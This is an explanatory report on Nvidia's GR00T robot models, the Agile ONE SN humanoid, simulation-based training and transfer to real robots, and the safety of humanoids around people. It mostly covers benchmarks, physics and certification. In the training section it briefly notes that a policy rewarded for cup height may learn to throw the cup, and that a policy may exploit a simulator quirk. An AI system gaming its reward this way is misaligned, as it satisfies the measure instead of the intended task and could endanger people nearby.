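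The next version, N1.6, was trained on a few thousand hours of data from robots under human control. For N1.7, Nvidia replaced the vision-language network and added 20,854 hours of video from cameras worn by people at work. Nvidia reports that increasing such video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion. In a later guide, it puts the improvement over N1.6 at 10% in one setting of the DROID robot-arm benchmark and 61% in another. In most later announcements, the model is called GR00T 1.7, without the N.

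Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026. It is a world action model, which predicts future camera images as well as the robot's actions. In *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 易 (2026) explains that if the robot is about to push a plug into a socket, the model predicts both how the arm will move and what the plug will look like once it touches the socket.

This makes it easier to learn from ordinary video. A film of a person loading a dishwasher shows what happens next, which a world action model can learn from, but it lacks the motor commands needed to train a model that predicts only actions. For GR00T N1, Nvidia worked around this by training another network to estimate an action from the difference between two frames. The new design does not need this estimate, and Nvidia has used far more video with it, about 403,000 hours according to 易. In one comparison,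 adding more human video raised the model's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%.

GR00T 2 builds on Cosmos, Nvidia's family of models for predicting video. The paper *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes training a model to predict the images that follow an action, the action that explains a set of images, or both together. Nvidia included failed attempts in the data, so that the model would also learn what happens when a grasp slips.

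The drawback is a larger model, since it has to generate images as well as movements. Moving to a new robot also still takes extra training, as Nvidia acknowledges in *What Is a World Action Model?*. For humanoids, Nvidia has made a lighter version, GR00T 2 Turbo, which takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction on a Unitree G1's Jetson Thor and passes the result to a whole-body controller. That time is between the TensorRT and PyTorch times for GR00T 1.7, so the SN's computer should be able to run it.

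It is unclear whether buyers of the SN will get GR00T 2. Gasgoo reported in October that the robot ships with version 1.7, but that was before Nvidia introduced the new model. Nvidia planned to release the GR00T 2 weights and code in December 2026, and on 1 December it again presented GR00T 2 as an open model for robotics. The first SNs should go on sale only in early 2027, so the preinstalled model may already be a generation old. Neither company appears to have announced a change. A laboratory could install GR00T 2 itself, but would have to adapt it to the SN's body unless Agile or Nvidia does so first.

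### How often GR00T 1.7 succeeds

The most informative test of GR00T 1.7 comes from Jiang and colleagues, who used it as the baseline for their own method. They tested the models on three assembly jobs using two YAM arms: a toy car (about two minutes), an electrical circuit (one minute) and a ten-stage toy called Gear Bot (five minutes). They trained each model further on 5 to 8 hours of robot data per job. For the circuit, they trained on 20 layouts and tested on 60 others.

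| Complete successes | Toy car | Circuit | Gear Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GR00T N1.7 with one earlier image | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GDN, a simpler kind of memory | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| RoboTTT | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 2 of 10 |

GR00T N1.7 finished 6 of 50 attempts (12%) but averaged 42% on a score that gives credit for partly finished work. Such a gap is normal for long jobs, because a robot that completes each of ten stages 90% of the time completes all ten in only 35% of its attempts.

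With 20 attempts per job, the success rates are rough. Three successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. RoboTTT's advantage on the circuit is too large to be chance, but its lead on the toy car is less certain.

Most of the failures that Jiang and colleagues describe occur because GR00T N1.7 works from the current images alone. When two stages of an assembly look alike, the images don't show which one the robot has reached, and the model skips a stage or makes the wrong movement. When the drill missed a screw in the roof of the toy car, models with little or no memory went on to the next stage as if the screw were tight. The SN would have the same problem if a researcher asked it to tap the cup twice, because the scene looks the same before and after the first tap. This limitation fits poorly with Nvidia's description of GR00T N1.7 as a model that reasons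 through multi-step tasks.

RoboTTT adds a memory of about 8,000 time steps, or four and a half minutes at 30 a second. Storing every image would make the model slower as the job went on. Instead, RoboTTT contains small networks that continue to learn while the robot works. At each step, it adjusts their parameters W:

W(new) = W(old) − η · gradient of ‖ f(K) − V ‖²

Here K and V are two encodings of what the robot has just sensed and done, f is the small network with parameters W, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Each update makes the network a little better at producing V from K. The network therefore stores the past in a fixed number of parameters, so each step takes the same time however long the job has lasted.

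The average score rose steadily with longer memory during pretraining, from 43.9% with 1,000 steps to 71.5% with 8,000, and had not levelled off. Giving GR00T N1.7 a memory of only one earlier image helped with the circuit but lowered its score on the toy car from 57% to 39.5%, perhaps because the model learned misleading patterns from the extra image.

The memory also made new uses possible. After watching a single video of a person building a circuit, RoboTTT built the same one in 6 of 10 attempts, while GDN never did. When someone pulled the roof off the toy car after the robot had installed it, RoboTTT put it back in 15 of 20 trials and GR00T N1.7 in 10. The memory also let RoboTTT learn from its own mistakes. Its score improved by 36% when the training data showed each error followed by a person's correction. GR00T N1.7, which has no memory, did not improve when the errors were included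 along with the corrections.

RoboTTT is a research model, and nothing suggests that the SN will ship with it. Ten of the study's eleven authors work at Nvidia and the other at Stanford, so it is not an independent test of GR00T 1.7. They had a reason to favor their own method over the baseline, but little reason to understate how well their employer's product performs. No laboratory independent of Nvidia seems to have published a comparable test.

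### Results for GR00T 2

Nvidia's figures for GR00T 2 are much higher, but for different tasks. Nvidia tested the model on 50 tasks that the robot had not performed before. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports an average success rate of 71% after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time, and the extra training took about half an hour on one consumer graphics card.

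Five demonstrations in three minutes means at most 36 seconds each, so these were short tasks. The assembly jobs that GR00T N1.7 failed at took between one and five minutes, so the two sets of results can't show how much better the new model is. In a direct comparison elsewhere, Nvidia says GR00T 2 succeeds more than twice as often as the leading vision-language-action models on unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar surroundings.

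Two figures for GR00T 2's performance without demonstrations are easy to confuse. 易 reports an average success rate of 40%, while Docca writes that the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. The second figure, though it sounds better, depends on the number of attempts, which neither source gives. For example, a robot that succeeds 15% of the time has an 80% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

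GR00T 2 can also learn a task from a person or from another robot. In one experiment, a robot learned from human demonstrations alone to lay a filter paper in a laboratory funnel and wet it, and succeeded 65% of the time. In another, a YAM arm assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts after demonstrations with a hand-held gripper. The robots had already trained on general movement data from their own hardware, so a laboratory with a new SN would first need to train the model on such data from the SN.

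For longer jobs, Nvidia puts a general reasoning model above GR00T 2. The reasoning model plans the task, checks progress and steps in when, for example, the robot drops a part. In a test with 100 attempts for each of three toys, this arrangement succeeded 97 or 98 times per toy, against 71 to 84 times for GR00T 2 alone, a difference far too large to be chance. The result also suggests another remedy for the skipped stages that Jiang and colleagues saw, which is to have a second model keep track of the job instead of relying on the first to remember it.

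General models can now also control robots on their own, and some do it surprisingly well in simulation. Docca reports that GR00T 2 ranks among the top three on four robot benchmarks, including RoboDojo, but the ranking covers only vision-language-action and world action models. Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo's 42 two-armed tasks in the company's own test. On another simulated benchmark, RoboLab-120, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8% of tasks, ahead of several specialised robot models, but it took an average of 18.56 seconds per decision. At 30 actions a second, the SN would need a sequence of 557 actions to keep moving while it waited, all based on a picture taken before the first action.

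## From a demonstration to a trained skill: data, simulation and transfer

A laboratory has to train GR00T 1.7 on examples from the SN's own body before the robot can put a cup on a tray. The table shows the usual inputs and outputs of each stage in the worked example that comes with the robot.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Record demonstrations | a person steering the robot | images, joint readings and commands |
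| Generate more data | the recordings and a simulated robot | many variations of each recording |
| Train | the data and GR00T 1.7 | a policy for the task |
| Evaluate in simulation | the policy and simulated test scenes | a success rate and examples of failures |
| Deploy | the policy | a program running on Jetson Thor |
| Test on the robot | the program and real objects | a real success rate and new recordings |

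Some laboratories may be able to practise before they have an SN. In June, Nvidia planned to publish a workflow of this kind for the Unitree G1 on the code- and model-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA Reveals Open Humanoid Robot Platform for Academic Research*.

### Recording demonstrations

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot, often with a headset that shows the robot's camera view and gloves or controllers that track the hands. Software converts the operator's hand positions into joint angles for the robot. The computer records these commands together with the camera images, the joint readings and an instruction such as "put the cup on the tray".

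A 20-second demonstration sampled 30 times a second gives 600 time steps. A hundred demonstrations contain about 33 minutes of movement, but collecting them takes an hour and 40 minutes if someone needs 40 seconds to put the cup back each time.

Many problems at this stage only show up after training. An operator standing next to the robot may see the cup while the robot's hand hides it from the cameras. The recording then contains a correct movement but no view of the cup that guided it, so the policy can't learn when to make that movement. If the operator often pauses before grasping, the policy may learn to pause too, and sometimes never start again. If every demonstration goes well, the data contains no example of how to recover when the hand drifts two centimetres off course.

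The SN's hands add another difficulty because human and robot fingers differ in length. Copying the operator's joint angles can leave the robot's thumb and index finger a centimetre apart when the operator's are touching. The conversion software has to match fingertip positions instead, and it can't always match all five at once. Neither company has named the teleoperation equipment for the SN.

### The robot's digital copy

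Every stage between recording and deployment can use a simulated SN. The robot comes with URDF and USD files for this, and Gasgoo reports that laboratories can load them directly into Nvidia's simulator, Isaac Sim, and its training software, Isaac Lab.

A URDF file (Unified Robot Description Format) lists the robot's rigid parts and the joints between them. For each part, it gives the mass, how that mass is distributed and a shape for detecting collisions. For each joint, it gives the axis, range of movement and maximum torque. A USD file (Universal Scene Description, a format from the film studio Pixar) can describe a whole scene, including the table, the cup, the lights and the surface materials.

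These files usually leave out the play in the gears and the delay between a command and the motor's response. If an arm moves at 50 centimetres a second, an unmodelled delay of 20 milliseconds puts the hand a centimetre away from its simulated position. A laboratory can reduce such errors by swinging a real joint back and forth, recording the motion, and adjusting the simulated friction and delay until the simulated motion matches the recording.

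### Multiplying the demonstrations

A hundred recordings cover only a hundred positions of the cup. Gasgoo does not name the SN's method for generating more, but a common one moves the cup in the simulator and moves the recorded hand path along with it:

H(new) = C(new) · C(old)⁻¹ · H(old)

The matrices C and H give the position and angle of the cup and the hand, respectively. The formula keeps the hand in the same place relative to the cup. For example, if the hand originally grasped the cup from 5 centimetres to its left, and the simulator turns the cup a quarter turn anticlockwise (seen from above), the hand now approaches from 5 centimetres away on the side nearer the robot. The simulator plays the new movement and keeps it only if the cup ends up on the tray.

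This check removes paths that run into the tray or go beyond the robot's reach, but it keeps grasps that work in the simulator even if they would slip in reality. The new data also contains no new strategies, because every variation repeats one that a person demonstrated.

A laboratory can vary the pictures as well as the movements. Cosmos Transfer, one of Nvidia's video models, can change the lighting and materials in a recording while keeping the motion. Rojas reports that Sereact, a German robotics company, already uses it with GR00T to train robots that handle goods in warehouses.

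### Isaac Lab 3.0 and its physics engines

Isaac Lab runs thousands of simulated robots at once, so a policy can gather years of practice in days. A program called a physics engine simulates movement in short time steps. At each step, it adds up the forces on every object, calculates how they change the object's speed and moves the object a little.

Version 3.0 lets researchers switch between two engines, PhysX and Newton. PhysX is Nvidia's older engine and began in video games. Newton is a newer open-source engine that Nvidia developed with Google DeepMind and others, and it runs on graphics processors. Nvidia announced with the test release in 2025 that the Linux Foundation manages the project. According to Docca, closer integration with Newton allows Isaac Lab to simulate cables, cloth and hands with many joints.

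Laboratories can also test a policy easily by running it in both engines. A policy that works in PhysX but fails in Newton has probably learned to exploit a quirk of PhysX, and would likely fail on the real robot too.

Docca also reports that Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton trained up to 2.5 times as fast as Isaac Lab 2.3 with PhysX on a benchmark of camera-guided hand tasks. The two setups differed in both engine and Isaac Lab version, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Newton. It also measured speed, and a faster simulation isn't necessarily more accurate.

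### Why contact between fingers and objects is hard to simulate

A swinging arm is easy to simulate because the forces on it change smoothly. A finger touching a cup is harder to simulate because the force jumps from zero to several newtons almost instantly.

Suppose a fingertip weighing 20 grams moves at 20 centimetres a second and the engine computes a step every 5 milliseconds. The fingertip moves a millimetre per step, so it can be up to a millimetre inside the cup before the engine detects the contact. If the engine treats the surface as a stiff spring of 10,000 newtons per metre, a millimetre of overlap produces a force of 10 newtons, which changes the fingertip's velocity by 2.5 metres a second over the next step. The fingertip then leaves the cup at 2.3 metres a second, more than eleven times its original speed. The engine can avoid this with much shorter steps, which make the simulation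 slower to compute, or with a softer surface, which lets the fingers sink into the cup. Many engines instead solve for the forces that just prevent the overlap, but with five fingers on a cup, many combinations of forces fit equally well, and the engine has to pick one.

Friction is the other main difficulty. If two fingers hold a cup from opposite sides, each has to press with at least this force:

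N = m · g / (2μ)

Here m is the mass of the cup, g is 9.81 metres per second squared and μ is the friction coefficient, which depends on both surfaces. For a 300-gram cup:

| Friction coefficient | Force needed from each finger |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.9 N |
| 0.5 | 2.9 N |
| 0.7 | 2.1 N |

A little water on the cup can change the friction coefficient by this much. Real fingertips also flatten against an object, which helps keep it from twisting. Many simulators treat each contact as a few points, so a simulated pen may turn between the fingers when a real one would stay still.

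### The simulation-to-reality gap

The simulation-to-reality gap is the drop in performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. If the policy succeeds in 95% of simulated attempts and 70% of real ones, the gap is 25 percentage points.

Some of the gap between simulation and reality comes from physics. A policy trained only with a friction coefficient of 0.5 may learn to grip a cup with 3 newtons of force, and will then drop a smoother one. The rest comes mainly from the images, since real cameras produce noise, glare and colours that the simulator doesn't reproduce exactly.

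The usual remedy is domain randomisation. Instead of one simulated world, the policy trains in thousands that differ in friction, mass, motor delay, lighting and camera position. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average reward over all of them:

maximise E[ R(π, ξ) ]

ξ stands for one random combination of these properties, R for the reward the policy earns in that world and E for the average. With friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.7, the policy will tend towards the firmest grip in the table, about 5 newtons, because it doesn't know how slippery the next cup will be. This works for a ceramic cup but may crush a paper one. A range that is too wide makes the robot clumsy, while a range that is too narrow may leave out the real world.

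More precise calibration allows narrower ranges. Docca describes one attempt to automate calibration, in which the company MicroAGI uses AI agents to build and calibrate simulations for a robot arm that swaps Ethernet cables. Docca gives no success rate.

### Training, evaluation and deployment

A laboratory can train the policy by imitation, in which GR00T learns to reproduce the demonstrations, or by reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward when the cup reaches the tray. The two work well in sequence, because imitation gives the robot a rough skill and reinforcement learning can then correct the grasps that miss by a few millimetres. Isaac Lab 3.0 includes a new library for applying reinforcement learning to models such as GR00T. The reward is the weak point, because a policy rewarded for the height of the cup may learn to throw it.

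Testing in simulation is quick and the results are precise. After 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with roughly 18 after 20 attempts on a real robot. But if the laboratory tests the policy in the simulator used to train it, the test has the same wrong friction and missing delays. The score is then much more useful for comparing two policies than for predicting how often the real cup will fall.

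Deployment fails for more ordinary reasons. The robot's software may number the joints in a different order from the simulator, or a camera may sit at a slightly different angle. Hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects the robot's real computer to a simulated body, can catch many such errors. If a mistake causes a fall, only the simulated robot falls. Washabaugh (2026), in *NVIDIA Isaac ROS 5.0 Advances Agentic, Open Source Robotics Development*, reports that the car-parts maker Magna does this with Isaac Sim. This testing would also suit the SN, since a fall could damage its hands.

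### GRAIL: training without a human operator

*GRAIL* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a real humanoid on generated data alone, without teleoperation. It was one of six finalists for the best paper awards at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026.

The researchers began with a 3D model of an object and placed it in a simulated room beside a human figure with the proportions of a Unitree G1. A video model then turned a picture of this scene into a video of the figure picking up the object. Because the researchers had built the scene, they knew the object's shape, the scale and the camera's position, which software would otherwise have to estimate from the video. This helped them reconstruct the movement in three dimensions and correct hands that floated beside the object or sank into it. They then converted the movement to the G1's joints. They produced more than 20,000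 sequences this way, using 1,000 objects and 1,000 terrains such as stairs and slopes.

The simulated robot still had to learn motor commands that would produce these movements without a fall. Xie and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in Isaac Lab on 64 graphics processors, each with 1,024 simulated environments, or 65,536 in total. Much of the reward had this form:

reward = w · exp(−d² / σ²)

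Here d is the distance between a part of the robot and its place in the planned movement, w is the weight of that part, and σ sets how strict the reward is. If σ were 10 centimetres, an error of 5 centimetres would earn 78% of the reward and an error of 20 centimetres would earn 2%. The robot also earned extra reward for keeping its fingers in contact with the object and for placing the thumb and index finger on opposite sides.

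In a simulated test with 124 movements and 43 objects, the controller succeeded 81.4% of the time, compared with 49.2% and 48.5% for two earlier methods, which did not control individual fingers. Success only required the object to stay within 20 centimetres of its planned path on average, which is a loose limit for an object as small as a cup. Copying a person's movement accurately is not enough to handle an object. A version without the part that tracks the object followed the planned body movement more closely than any other version, but succeeded only 39.7% of the time.

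For the real G1, the researchers trained new policies that used images from the head camera. They randomised the appearance of the simulated images and aligned the simulated camera with the real one. They trained the pick-up policy on 200 sequences for each of five objects, then tested it ten times on each of those objects and ten times on each of five new ones.

| Object in training | Successes out of 10 | New object | Successes out of 10 |
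|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 10 | Spray can | 10 |
| Tea box | 10 | Peach | 9 |
| Wet wipes | 9 | Flashlight | 8 |
| Carrot | 7 | Medicine bottle | 8 |
| Apple | 6 | Lint roller | 5 |
| **Total** | **42 of 50** | **Total** | **40 of 50** |

The policy did almost as well with the new objects, failing only two more times in 50 attempts. The results for individual objects are hard to explain. A peach and an apple have similar shapes, yet in ten attempts each, the robot picked up one nine times and the other six. This could easily be chance. A separate policy for climbing stairs succeeded in 90% of attempts.

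This is good evidence that a humanoid can learn to grasp from simulation alone. The evidence is weaker for the finer work the SN's hands are meant for. The GRAIL policy gave each hand a single command, open or close, which moved seven finger joints into a preset grasp. The SN has 20 joints per hand, and a task such as turning a screw between the fingertips needs many of them to move separately. The policies also ran ten times a second on a desktop computer connected to the robot, not on board. The main results don't include the same policies' success rates in simulation, so they don't show how much performance dropped when the skill was transferred to the real robot.

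GRAIL also leaves some manual work. Each object needs a 3D model, the researchers discarded a sizeable share of the sequences, and a substantially different kind of movement still requires more training. Most of the researchers work at Nvidia, and the others at the University of California, Los Angeles.

### Human 1M and SimReady

In October, Nvidia released two datasets that can be used for this kind of training. One of them, Human 1M, contains videos of people doing many different activities, filmed from three synchronised viewpoints, with their hand positions tracked in 3D. The extra viewpoints help when a hand hides the object from one camera. The recordings contain no robot commands, but the hand tracking partly makes up for this because software can convert a hand's path into robot arm movements.

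Nvidia offers Human 1M on Hugging Face, but only partners in its Cosmos Coalition get the full dataset, according to 凤凰网科技. Docca writes that GR00T 2's training data included 100,000 hours of open human video, and links this figure to Human 1M. That is about a quarter of the roughly 403,000 hours of video used to train the model, so an outside laboratory probably can't repeat the full training even if all 100,000 hours are public.

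Nvidia's Video to Data workflow, a related tool, turns a laboratory's own video of a person into a simulated robot demonstration. A student could film the cup task and leave the robot free for someone else, though the method will work less well whenever the cup hides the fingers.

The SimReady Central Library contains more than 2,000 simulated robots and factory objects. Besides looking right, a simulation-ready 3D model needs a mass, a collision shape and surface properties such as friction. Preparing such models by hand is slow, so the library should save time for laboratories with industrial tasks, though it may help less with kitchens or hospitals. Xie and colleagues took their 1,000 objects from four other sources, including a set of kitchen objects and a program that generates 3D models.

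### Three workflows for the DGX Station

Nvidia also published three open-source workflows for the DGX Station, an AI computer that fits beside a desk. One improves GR00T 1.7 by reinforcement learning. Another trains skills for dexterous hands, so it is the most relevant to the SN, which has 40 finger joints.

The third uses ChatGPT Astra, OpenAI's general model, to post-train a Cosmos world model, which then generates synthetic data. A general video model may not have been trained on footage of an SN hand, so it could draw the hand with the wrong fingers or show a cup passing through a tray. Post-training on videos from the laboratory should reduce such mistakes.

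Neither 凤凰网科技 nor Rojas explains specifically what Astra does in this process. Rojas says only that it is combined with Isaac and Cosmos for data generation, training and evaluation. Astra might prepare the data, start the training runs and check the results, as a programmer would, or it might write descriptions of the videos. It presumably runs on OpenAI's servers, so a laboratory with confidential recordings should check what data is sent there.

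These workflows make the methods easier to try, but they don't give a laboratory the computing power of Nvidia's researchers. GRAIL's training used 64 processors, while a DGX Station is built around a single, much faster processor. A small team would need to work with fewer objects or wait longer.

### How much time the platform saves

Nvidia's two estimates of the time saved cover different work. The two or three months that Spencer Huang mentioned to Reuters come mostly from hardware work, and the saving depends on what a laboratory would otherwise use. A laboratory that would otherwise buy a complete Unitree humanoid saves much less time than one that would combine a body, hands and cameras from three suppliers.

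The reduction from "weeks to days" refers to setup, but reports differ on which setup work it covers. Gasgoo links it to loading the robot's files into the simulator, 凤凰网科技 to the initial configuration of the whole system, and EconoTimes to connecting the development tools. Loading a finished robot model can take minutes, so the figure more plausibly covers a broader part of the setup.

Adding the two figures together could count the weeks of software setup twice, since Huang's months may already include them. Neither estimate comes with a published measurement. A simple way to measure the saving would be to give one team an SN and another the separate parts, and record how long each takes to complete the same task for the first time.

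Even the higher estimate, three months, is only about 8% of a three-year doctorate. The saving matters more for a six-month student project, which might otherwise end before the robot had performed even a simple task.

### Can skills move to the full-size Agile ONE?

Agile says developers can carry "skills" over to the Agile ONE, but it hasn't specified whether these are finished policies, recorded data or simulated tasks. The differences between the robots affect each of these differently.

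| | Agile ONE SN | Agile ONE |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.40 m | 1.74 m |
| Weight | about 43 kg | 69 kg |
| Payload | 3 kg per arm | 20 kg |
| Hands | Wuji, 20 joints each | Agile, 21 joints each |
| AI system | GR00T 1.7 | Agile's own |

The larger Agile ONE's body measurements come from RoboHorizon. If its arms scale with its height, the same joint angles would move its hand 24% further than the SN's. A movement that takes the SN's hand 40 centimetres forward to the cup would take the Agile ONE's hand about 50 centimetres forward, and it would hit the cup.

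The camera's view also changes. If a cup stands on a table 90 centimetres high, half a metre in front of the camera, the SN looks down at it at about 39 degrees and the Agile ONE at about 56, assuming each camera is 10 centimetres below the top of the robot's head. A laboratory that plans to transfer its work to the Agile ONE could reduce the difference by using a 72-centimetre table for the SN, which is as high relative to the SN as a 90-centimetre bench is to the larger robot.

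Balance is harder to transfer. The Agile ONE is 1.6 times as heavy and 1.24 times as tall, so gravity produces roughly twice the torque on its joints in the same posture, and it needs its own whole-body controller. If both controllers accepted the same commands, such as a target position for each hand, the policy that sends those commands might need only modest retraining. Agile hasn't announced a shared set of commands.

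The hands could be the hardest part to transfer. A simple command to open or close, like the one in GRAIL, would transfer easily because each hand could carry it out in its own way. A policy that moves 20 Wuji joints separately doesn't map directly onto a hand with 21 joints. The two hands' touch readings would probably differ too.

There is little direct evidence for such a transfer. Docca writes that GR00T 2 can transfer skills between different robot bodies without robot demonstrations, but gives no success rate. The closest figures are GR00T 2's 60% and 65% after demonstrations with a hand-held gripper or by people. Neither experiment transferred a skill from one humanoid to a larger one with different hands. In GRAIL, Xie and colleagues gave their human figure the G1's proportions before generating any movements, which suggests that proportions matter.

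Their method also suggests the most promising way for Agile to transfer skills from the SN to the Agile ONE. A laboratory could keep the task, objects and reward from its work on the SN, replace the simulated robot with an Agile ONE and train again. This would require computing time but few new demonstrations. Agile could test the benefit by training the larger robot on the same task with and without the SN's data, and counting how many demonstrations each version needs to reach, say, 90% success.

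## Safety of the people around the robot

According to Reuters, the small size of the SN makes it "easier and safer" for researchers to handle. Whether it is safer depends largely on what happens when it falls. A rough measure is the energy that the robot releases on the way down:

E = m · g · h

Here m is the robot's mass, g is 9.81 metres per second squared and h is the height of its centre of mass. The SN, at 40 kilograms and with its centre of mass at 0.7 metres, releases about 275 joules, as much as a 7-kilogram bowling ball dropped from four metres. The lowest and highest published weights give 233 and 295 joules.

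| Robot | Weight | Height | Energy of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGILOped | 14.5 kg | 1.10 m | 78 J |
| Agile ONE SN | 40 kg | 1.40 m | 275 J |
| Agile ONE | 69 kg | 1.74 m | 589 J |

The table assumes a centre of mass at half the robot's height. By this measure, the SN is less than half as dangerous as the full-size Agile ONE, whose height and weight come from heise online. But the SN is not small by research standards. *AGILOped* (Ficht, Denninger and Behnke, 2025) describes a humanoid that one person can operate without a gantry, the overhead frame from which laboratories often hang a robot in case it falls. The SN weighs almost three times as much as that robot. Britain's workplace safety regulator gives a guideline of 25 kilograms for a man lifting a load close to the body, so lifting a fallen SN should take two people or a hoist.

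The energy that reaches a person also depends on where they are. If the SN topples stiffly towards someone standing 70 centimetres away, its head hits them about 1.2 metres above the floor, roughly in the chest, after releasing 37 joules. The Agile ONE would hit the same person at 1.6 metres, around the face, with about 50 joules. Someone crouching beside the SN to plug in a cable would be hit much harder, because the robot would have longer to speed up. Just above the floor, its head would be moving at about 6.4 metres a second, or 23 kilometres an hour.

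The formula does not include stopping distance, the shape of the part that hits, or walking speed. Stopping 275 joules within 2 centimetres takes an average force of almost 14,000 newtons, while 10 centimetres of soft padding would reduce it to 2,750. A sharp edge concentrates the force on a small patch of skin. The Agile ONE carries about 138 joules of kinetic energy at its top speed of 2 metres a second, before any fall, but the SN's speed is unpublished.

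The SN could also pinch someone without falling. Its strongest joint produces up to 140 newton-metres, enough to squeeze a finger caught 5 centimetres from the joint's axis with 2,800 newtons. For robot arms that work next to people, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives a limit of 140 newtons for clamping a hand or finger. The SN's low payload does not protect people this close to a joint.

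Some of the public evidence on the safety of humanoids near people comes from disputes rather than tests. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, an American humanoid maker, alleged that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied the allegations. They concerned robots larger than the SN, so they are little help in estimating the SN's risk.

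### Why an emergency stop can make things worse

Conventional factory robots shut down when a person comes too close, as eWeek's *Nvidia's New 'Halos' System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* (2026) explains. This works for an arm bolted to the floor, because brakes lock its joints when the power is cut. But a standing humanoid needs constant small corrections to stay upright. Without power, it topples stiffly if its joints have brakes. Otherwise, its legs buckle, and its hips can reach the floor in about half a second.

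The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines distinguishes three kinds of stop:

| Kind of stop | Arm bolted to the floor | Standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0: cut the power at once | brakes hold the arm in place | the robot falls |
| Category 1: stop under control, then cut the power | the arm slows down and locks | the robot sits or squats, then switches off |
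| Category 2: stop under control, keep the power on | the arm holds its position | the robot stands still and keeps balancing |

ISO's standard for emergency stops accepts only categories 0 and 1, so a humanoid that freezes while standing has not made an emergency stop under that standard. Category 1 is usually the better option. The arms stop, the legs keep balancing while the robot lowers itself, and the power goes off only after it is down.

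If the SN needed two seconds to sit down, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second would cover 3.2 metres in that time. A toppling SN with one arm above its head might reach another 1.9 metres. For the robot to be seated before anyone is within reach, the system would have to react when a person is still about 5 metres away, and many laboratories are smaller than that.

A controlled stop also needs working balance software, which may be what has failed, so designers need a fallback for a robot that is already tipping over. One option is to short-circuit the motor windings. The motors then resist being turned, even without power, and the legs fold more slowly.

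A gantry avoids much of the problem and is the obvious choice for testing a new balance controller, but it has its own danger. A 2025 video shows a Unitree H1 humanoid thrashing violently while hanging from a tether. Its owner said the team had started a whole-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. The policy had presumably been trained with the feet on the floor, so none of its corrections had the expected effect.

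Neither 凤凰网科技 nor Gasgoo explains what the SN does when someone presses its emergency stop. Their sensor lists also omit the proximity sensors that Agile advertises for the full-size Agile ONE, though the SN's lidar could partly replace them. For factories with flat floors, *Agile ONE humanoid robot for industrial applications* (Bergmeier, 2026) describes putting a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base, which makes operation safer. The SN has legs, though a laboratory that studies only hands might also prefer a wheeled base.

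### What Halos checks

Nvidia (2026) launched Halos for Robotics on 22 June to supply ready-made safety components for robots. It extends a system Nvidia developed for self-driving vehicles. The hardware consists of IGX Thor, an industrial computer, and the Holoscan Sensor Bridge, which connects sensors and motors to the computer. The software, Halos OS, includes a basic operating system called Halos Core and a template for monitoring robots with external cameras.

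IGX Thor has the same headline computing performance and memory as the SN's Jetson Thor. Nvidia says it differs from a general-purpose computer in its built-in safety hardware, above all a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock and connections that is physically separate from the part that runs the AI. If the main processor crashes, the island can still send a stop signal.

While the robot runs, the hardware monitors voltages, temperatures and clock signals, and a watchdog detects graphics programs that hang. The hardware can also test its memory and circuits for hidden faults. Halos Core collects the errors and passes them to the safety island. These checks can detect faults in the computer, but they can't detect when a policy running on a working computer makes a bad decision, such as swinging an arm into someone's face.

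The camera template deals with people more directly, using cameras on the walls or ceiling to track everyone in the area. A program on the safety island can slow or stop the robot, and another program checks whether the camera images are still reliable. If the lights dim or steam covers a lens, the system relies on the robot's own safety functions instead of the cameras.

Nvidia gives the example of a forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's own sensors often mistake the trailer walls for obstacles, so the system switches off the onboard protection while the forklift is inside and the loading area is empty, and switches it back on when a worker enters. This saves time, but if the cameras miss a person, the onboard protection stays off too. A research laboratory has less reason to accept that risk to save time, and could leave the onboard protection on and use the cameras only to trigger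 extra stops.

In its technical article, Nvidia describes Halos Core as certified to automotive safety standards and cites outside assessments for both vehicles and robots. In its June announcement, Nvidia was more cautious about the robotics version, saying that TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was still inspecting IGX Thor, Halos OS and the Sensor Bridge for "certification readiness". Halos Core for IGX was available only in early access.

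The safety island is "SIL 3 capable". SIL stands for safety integrity level, a scale from 1 to 4 in the functional safety standard IEC 61508. For a function in continuous use, SIL 3 allows less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. "Capable" means that engineers can use the part in a SIL 3 system, but the rest of the robot still has to qualify.

Nvidia also runs an inspection laboratory that checks whether a robot maker has integrated Halos correctly. An American accreditation body has approved the laboratory, but Nvidia has a commercial interest in the products the laboratory inspects. An outside agency issues the final certificate, which reduces this concern. Agility was the first company to adopt parts of Halos for Robotics. It adopted them for the system that detects people around its humanoid Digit.

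Agile plans to connect the SN's own safety protocols to Halos, according to 凤凰网科技. On 5 December, Rojas only repeated the October announcement, so there is no sign that this work is finished. It is unclear how the integration would work, because Halos OS runs on IGX Thor and the SN has a Jetson Thor. Agile could change the computer, add a second one or adopt only some of the software. Gasgoo mentions "design, verification, and software", so much of the integration may concern how Agile develops the robot rather than adding a new safety device to it.

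### Why a learned policy is hard to certify

GR00T 1.7 contains no written rule such as "if a person is closer than half a metre, stop the arm". An assessor could read such a rule, test it at 49 and 51 centimetres, and check what happens when the distance sensor fails. The model's behaviour near people results instead from 3 billion parameters, and a small change in the image, such as a patterned sleeve, may change the movement.

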